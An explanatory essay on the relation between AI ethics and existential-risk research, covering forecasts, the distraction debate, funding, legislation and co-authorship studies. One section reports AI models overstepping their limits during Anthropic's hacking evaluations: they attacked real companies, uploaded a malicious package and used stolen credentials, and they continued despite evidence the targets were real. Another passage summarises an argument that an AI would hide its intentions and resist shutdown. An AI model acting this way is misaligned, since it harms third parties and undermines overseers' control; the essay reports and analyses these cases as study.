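Such forecasts can be very hard to refute. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. Take the top of that range, and spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026. The chance of getting through the first ten years is then:

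0.9^(10/74) ≈ 0.986

Ten safe years would therefore be 98.6% likely if the forecast were right and 100% likely if there were no risk, so people who lived through them would learn almost nothing about which was true. Few forecasters think the risk is spread evenly over time, but those who expect most of it to come late would be even harder to refute in the next decade.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by predicting near-term events. The novice trial tested one step in the argument about biological weapons, and its result counted against predictions of a large effect. After seeing the result and each other's estimates, the forecasters agreed more closely about biological risk. That doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate, since they may have been copying each other.

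Audits, by contrast, are easy to check but usually come after the harm. Detroit agreed to new rules after its police had arrested Robert Williams, and AI Forensics could count Grok's images only after Grok had posted them. Internal audits can start before release, but they too depend on someone imagining what could go wrong. For most harms, a late discovery is still very useful because the company can fix the system and compensate the victims. It would be useless after an extinction, which is the best argument for studying that danger with weaker evidence than an auditor would accept.

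### Four questions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

People often describe ethics research as "near-term" and existential-risk research as "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels merge four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
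- **Certainty:** are the effects fairly certain and well understood, or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the research cover effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Each answer lies on a spectrum, and the answers need not go together. Present systems could have effects that last for generations, for example by making inequality permanent or changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such questions because they belonged to neither camp. The four questions separate these examples:

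| | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Barcelona's hiring process | An ordinary search tool | Now | A measured gap with unknown causes | Lost chances of a job |
| Lasting inequality caused by present scoring systems | Today's AI | Over decades | Plausible but hard to measure | Could affect a whole society |
| Extinction caused by AI | Probably well beyond today's | Unknown | Disputed | Everyone |

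The distinctions can clear up arguments in which people misunderstand each other's claims. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's case for worrying did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Another computer scientist, Andrew Ng, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", which is also mainly a claim about whether the work could be productive.

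Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the questions are not completely independent. Someone who wants to study the largest possible effects may have to accept more speculation. "Certainty" can also mean certainty that a gap exists or certainty about its cause, and researchers can be fairly sure of a gap, as in Barcelona, without knowing what caused it. The line between today's AI and "much more advanced" AI also keeps moving. Models that can work for a day and break into a company's computers would have looked advanced in 2020, but they were current products by 2026.

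### When Anthropic's models attacked real companies

The contrast between the two fields is also weakest in those break-ins. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises that require the model to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built some of them. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

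After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had also attacked real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases from that review. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an outside company but stopped when it identified the target as real.

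Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The two companies it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. A scheme that relied on victims' reports would therefore have missed both cases.

In July, Anthropic said these events were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. In September it withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for this kind of follow-up in general, because a model can do something bad for a harmless reason.

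Anthropic's main test resembled the audits that change only the name on a CV. Its staff restarted the models partway through the attacks and altered the evidence. Mythos 5 carried on when staff strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

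The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four cases to a supplier problem rather than four separate model failures, because one partner built all the exercises involved. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the open connection only gave the models an opportunity to attack and did not make them do it. A supplier's mistake also can't explain another test, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it still took unauthorised actions.

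Part of the explanation may be a product decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task had no legitimate solution. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

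Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 case, and that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

These were documented harms to real organisations, and an ethics researcher could have written much of the investigation. Anthropic also calls the incidents "warning shots", which is an argument about the future. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The models lacked even the first item on Vermeer's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction, which is the goal of doing so. The incidents are strong evidence that present models can be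 reckless and that recklessness in a more capable model could do more damage, but much weaker evidence that such a model would try to take control.

Outside investigators now want the same things as auditors of hiring software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that reports based on public information omit what an investigator most needs, such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history. METR has asked for complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models itself, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and to let employees share confidential information with it. La Quadrature du Net had no comparable access and had to rebuild a French welfare model from descriptions of its design.

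## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

Concern about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about the harm AI does now, and the limited evidence on funding doesn't show that AI ethics research has lost money because of it. The evidence on laws is mixed. Critics have a better case that AI companies gain from talk of all-powerful machines, but that doesn't show the danger isn't real.

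The distraction argument is the claim that attention to extinction draws attention, money or law away from present harms. It combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

| | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Experiments and polls |
| Money | Ethics groups lose grants to existential-risk groups | Grant records |
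| Law | Lawmakers deal with extinction instead of present harms | Bills passed, delayed or vetoed |
| Company strategy | AI companies use talk of extinction to attract money and avoid liability | What companies lobby for and what they get |

### The open letters of 2023

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" (reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 2,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

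On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The March letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and four of that paper's authors replied within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, and named three: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told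 Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The four wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and others affected by AI to have a say.

The reply is a little unfair to the letter. The letter's signatories asked for watermarks, which address synthetic media, one of the present harms listed in the reply. They also asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But the letter did not mention the people who label data or moderate content for low pay, and its most memorable passages were about machines replacing humanity.

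### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader criticism in a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists. Singularitarians expect superintelligent machines to transform the world. Cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space. Rationalists here are members of an online community devoted to better reasoning, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky has been a central figure. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously because so many people may live then.

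In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym saved them from listing every movement each person belonged to. Gebru says she mainly wanted to understand how eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, had influenced the people trying to build human-level AI.

If this history is right, the people who fear superintelligence and the people racing to build it have much in common. Torres concludes that even those now asking for a slowdown can't be trusted, because they will join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with existential-risk research, reports this argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and disagrees with most of it. He concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind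 and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and then kept racing. But he objects that Gebru and Torres devote many pages to linking their opponents to discredited ideas. He also accuses them of cutting off a quotation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton just before Hinton said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention too.

The history is relevant to whom the public should trust to make decisions about AI, but it is poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because someone can hold strange views about space colonies and still be right about the risks of AI.

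### The argument in 2026

The distraction argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. In an interview with *WIRED* that month, quoted by Moskovitz (2026), Gebru compared AI models that had "gone rogue" to a collapsed bridge, saying that people ask who built the bridge so badly rather than why it decided to collapse.

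On 1 October, Timnit Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. She said company heads market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable. In November, she told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the underlying message is that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts.

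Others had made similar arguments in September without sharing all of Gebru's politics. Andrew Ng, who has founded several AI companies, called the warnings science fiction and a public relations campaign meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Another article argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 and said the constant focus on extinction had made things worse, but he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought some of Coxon's claims were true (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

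### Does it change what the public worries about?

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone.

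Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. This is how those ratings compared with the control group's:

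| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of comparisons. Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction argument implies. The exception, a fall in the perceived impact of present harms in the second study, was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present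 harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't crowd out other worries. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because participants read only five items and answered immediately. They could also rate every worry highly, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. In an earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, reading about AI safety even increased support for dealing with ethics problems.

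Existential-risk groups have struggled to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some groups now pay to reach an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make with it had 1.6 million.

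However, even if the public worries about bias as much as ever, the government may still focus its budgets and laws on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which are evidence that concern about extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but don't show whether it diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

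### Does it take money from ethics research?

Grants to two of the best-known ethics groups grew after the letters of 2023, when any shift of money from ethics research to extinction risk should have appeared. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and in October 2025 a group of foundations including Ford and MacArthur promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI.

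Existential-risk research has received larger single gifts than AI ethics research. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million, several hundred times DAIR's grant from Ford that year. This helps explain why ethics researchers feel outspent. But the tokens' value was volatile, and the gift came two years before the letters.

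Whether one field took money from the other depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded, so a large funding gap doesn't show that it did. Much of the money for existential-risk research comes from effective altruists, who might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets or pandemic prevention. Ethics groups lose money only if the same donors are choosing between the two fields, and the Ford Foundation doesn't seem to have been doing that in 2023.

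These figures cover only a few donors. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may date from before the letters. Häggström cites a wider review of search interest, social media followers, policy and funding, which found that ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. That growth rules out a collapse in either, but it can't show what would have happened without the letters, because ChatGPT had made all AI topics more popular.

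Asked what needed to change in American science, Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that research incentives should not depend on corporations or the military. This dependence seems a more serious problem for the field than competition for funding from people who worry about extinction, since Google could end the employment of two team leaders within three months.

### Does it change the law?

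In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how concern about extinction could crowd out other issues in lawmaking. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and regulators can't study every danger at once. Rules can also conflict. A ban on publishing powerful models might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to examine and help the largest companies keep their lead.

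Governments have often dealt with both extinction risk and present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other national and international bodies were already working on present harms.

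California is a useful test because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on bills of both kinds:

| Date | Bill | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | Signed |
| October 2025 | SB 7 | Employers using software to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed |
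| October 2025 | SB 243 | Companion chatbots, including the danger of suicide | Signed |

Of the four bills, one on catastrophic risk and one on present harms succeeded, and one of each failed. When Newsom rejected SB 1047, he objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, so a concern about how people use AI counted against a law on catastrophes. He rejected SB 7 because he thought it covered too many harmless tools, not because he preferred to work on extinction. Four bills are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't suggest that attention to one kind of harm simply comes at the expense of the other.

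The European Union's policy is harder to explain for people who deny that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, even though duties for the most capable general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. But supporters of the delay cited business costs and missing technical standards, not the risk of extinction.

### What do companies gain?

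Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. That is plausible. A founder can sincerely fear superintelligence and still find that the fear impresses investors.

It is hard to show that fear of extinction attracted investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed people and its success both attracted investment and made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if talk of extinction did attract some of the investment, that alone would not show that it reduced attention to present harms.

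Ng has long suspected large companies of wanting strict licensing rules that would hold back smaller competitors and people who publish their models, whereas Gebru thinks companies want to regulate themselves. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit Gebru's view better. Two days before her October interview, the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the government's hands-off approach.

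But companies in most industries would rather regulate themselves, whether or not anyone thinks their products could cause extinction. Talk of extinction has also led to demands that AI companies dislike, such as a pause in training. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the most prominent American bill on catastrophic AI risk at the time. Their opposition is evidence that they weren't spreading fear in order to get such laws.

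Gebru's bridge comparison is sound as a point about liability. A company should answer for what its product does, even if nobody told the product to do it. But studying a model's behaviour can make its maker more accountable. Engineers investigate why bridges collapse, and courts often learn from their findings that the builder was at fault. When Anthropic asked why its models had attacked real companies, part of the answer was its own decision to leave out some safety training.

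### The people who want AI sped up

Companies and officials also use the distraction argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, but he was not calling for measures against present harms, such as more audits of hiring software.

This supports Häggström's main argument, that both fields have more reason to oppose "accelerationists" than each other. Accelerationists think the greatest danger is that regulation will slow AI down, and he names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun as examples. He observes that any two of the three camps can ally against the third. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist,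 argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Torres would group the existential-risk researchers with the accelerationists, while Häggström would group them with the ethicists because both want companies to be more careful.

He expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He is closer to the existential-risk side, so he may have noticed ethicists' complaints more readily. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes grievances on both sides and calls the division into two camps a false binary.

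A common opponent gives the two fields a reason to cooperate on particular laws, though not on everything. Both could support outside testing and disclosure of training data. A law that let only a few licensed companies build powerful models might reassure some existential-risk researchers, but Gebru would see it as the concentration of power she has been warning about.

### The case for giving extinction priority

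The most important remaining question is whether the danger of extinction is real. Some distraction might be worthwhile if it is, but if it isn't, any money spent on it is wasted, even if nobody was distracted.

Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so there is no reason to think people are the most intelligent things possible. Engineers may therefore, perhaps soon, build a machine that surpasses people at whatever it takes to gain power. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, he adds, so such a machine could pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the machine would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, gathered resources and hid its intentions from anyone who might switch it off. In his view, people would be in its way unless its makers had given it goals that fit human welfare.

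Richards and colleagues reply that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. Killing everyone would make sense for it only after machines had taken over mining, shipping and manufacturing, and people would notice that happening. They consider extinction possible but very unlikely. Häggström answers a related objection by arguing that an AI without robots could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Such an AI would still need people, so the dependence argument is still a fairly good one against sudden extinction. It is weaker against a loss of control, because people could lose control while still running the power stations.

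Even a small chance of extinction may deserve a lot of effort, because so many people would die. *Big bang, low bar* defends this principle against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The calculation is:

expected lives saved = people alive × chance of extinction × share of that chance removed

Suppose the chance is 1%, and a research programme reduces it by one-thousandth of itself, from 1% to 0.999%:

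8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

If the chance is only 0.01%, the same programme saves far fewer:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 800

If the programme costs $100 million, that is $1,250 per life saved in the first case and $125,000 in the second. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the programme would be better value than nets only in the first case. The cost per life saved would be the same for both if the chance of extinction were 0.25%.

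The calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermists would add everyone who might be born later, which could make the total thousands of times larger. Häggström still accepts that argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because the danger to people alive today is easier to understand and seems urgent enough.

### Invented probabilities, justice and tractability

One objection is that these numbers are guesses, and estimates differ greatly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The programme would save 240,000 expected lives by the experts' estimate and 30,400 by the superforecasters'. The share of the risk that research removes is even more uncertain.

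Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is worthwhile however unlikely God's existence is, because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so the size of the chance no longer matters. This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on astronomical numbers of future people, but not to the calculation above, in which the loss is finite and a hundredfold change in the chance changes the answer a hundredfold. Refusing to estimate a probability doesn't avoid the problem, since a government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk were negligible. But the range of estimates is a good reason not to rely entirely on one of them.

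Another objection is about justice. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster. She argues that waiting for a danger that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until they reach that person.

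Extinction would kill poor people too, and they far outnumber billionaires. But a sum of expected lives leaves out the difference between a wrong someone has committed and bad luck, which Whittaker is right to insist on. Detroit owed Robert Williams a remedy because its police had wrongly arrested him, and it would have owed him one even if the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. The objection shows that governments and companies can't use a future danger as an excuse for ignoring people they have already harmed, but not that they should ignore the danger.

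The tractability objection is that researchers may not know how to reduce the risk. Häggström himself says nobody has presented a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligence. Some safety work may even have increased the danger, so the share of risk removed could be negative. Researchers who wanted models to follow human wishes helped develop the training method that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell, and its success sped up the AI race. Ethics researchers, by contrast, can point to results such as the smaller error gaps after Gender Shades.

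Existential-risk researchers now also have some practical problems to work on, including how to contain and monitor models that break into other companies' computers. Solving these problems would prevent damage in the next few years whether or not extinction is likely. That seems a better reason to fund the researchers than estimates of the probability of extinction, which no one can check.

### Is AI too unreliable to be dangerous?

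Gebru's description of AI as "faulty" and "unreliable" suggests another reason not to worry about extinction, that AI doesn't work well enough to cause it. This was easier to believe in 2023. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. METR measures this by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

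A 27-hour time horizon also means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so critics who call it unreliable have a point. But an unreliable system can still do great harm. Someone using a model to break into a computer can try again, and if each attempt had an even chance and the attempts were independent, five would give:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Attempts at the same task are not really independent, because a model may fail each time for the same reason. Even so, an attacker can tolerate many more failures than a hospital can.

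AI systems can also cause harm because they are unreliable. A wrong match from face-search software led to Williams's arrest, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies after misjudging the evidence that their targets were real. Richards and colleagues doubt that superintelligence will kill everyone, but they think a flawed and not very intelligent AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions.

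METR's result is strong evidence against the idea that AI's abilities are mostly marketing. It doesn't show that extinction is near, because the tasks are largely software tasks with answers METR can check, and the time horizon measures what a model can do rather than what it would try to do.

### The complaint about ethics research

Existential-risk researchers and engineers respond that ethics proposals are hard to turn into engineering. This is true of some proposals in the reply to the pause letter but not others. "We should be building machines that work for us" gives a programmer nothing specific to implement, but the requirements to publish training data and label synthetic media are specific, and companies could start on both immediately.

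Some of the vaguer demands, such as giving gig workers a say in how an app sets their pay, need action from a legislature or a union rather than better code. Existential-risk research can also be criticized for vagueness. "Align superintelligence with human values" is at least as hard to program as "be fair", and researchers have spent decades debating what fairness means.

### What AI researchers worry about

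Some AI researchers are concerned about both extinction and present harms. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. More than half also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

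Only about 15% of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. The survey is better evidence that many researchers worry about extinction than that 5% is an accurate estimate.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the next five years, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. The experts thought the most severe harms would come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new steps. With practical safeguards, five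 risks remained above 10%. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons, as well as environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, both of which ethics researchers study.

"Catastrophe" here is much less than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold. Even with that threshold, the estimates look high. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and the other six have at least 5%, the expected number of risks causing a catastrophe within five years is at least 2.1, although one event could count towards several risks. The panel was also not a random sample of AI researchers, so its ranking is more useful than its percentages.

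*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, asked experts to name the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that such a catastrophe is impossible. Another said the most pressing risk was unethical corporations using AI, not an evil AI destroying humanity.

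## Where do the two fields overlap, and do they work together?

AI ethics researchers and existential-risk researchers share several practical problems, such as getting access to companies' models, but they seldom write papers together or discuss each other's arguments. Two studies have measured this separation. It is real, but smaller than some of the best-known figures suggest.

### Who writes papers with whom

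Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "worker surveillance". Many of these papers were mainly about something else, so they used a language model to remove them, which left 6,442.

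A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and one with both counted as mixed. Authors got their labels the same way, from all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people with the same label.

This figure probably overstates the separation. Two people who write all their papers together always get the same label, so the method guarantees some of the similarity it finds. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with randomly shuffled labels, but that doesn't correct for this. The result also depends on how they treated mixed authors, who made up 51% of the total. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

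The labels are also imprecise. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, although ethics researchers have studied it for years. Someone who makes image classifiers more robust can count as a safety researcher without ever thinking about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they had not been peer-reviewed, many appear again at conferences, and there was no practical way to find all the relevant ones. But safety researchers publish much of their work only as preprints or blog posts, so the study misses many people who work on existential risk. Those people may have even fewer co-authors in ethics than the safety researchers who publish at conferences.

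The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying table counts authors, not papers. In that table, 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, so it is weak evidence about the divide between the fields.

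Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of researchers they could connect in five steps from co-author to co-author. They connected 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, perhaps because ethics draws on many disciplines.

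### Who discusses whose arguments

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers, including preprints, rather than who wrote them. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each of their 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions) and on integration (how far the paper combined the two fields' ideas). A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. They left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

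| | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field. Only 32 rejected the other field's approach outright, and 26 of those were ethics papers. One argument in these papers was that fears of losing control of AI are based on the assumption that it works better than many deployed systems do.

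Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. Someone testing a new fairness measure has no particular reason to mention extinction. A quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers referred to the other field, usually in passing.

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first two figures are a better measure of the model's reliability, because the model's reasons had influenced the later scores.

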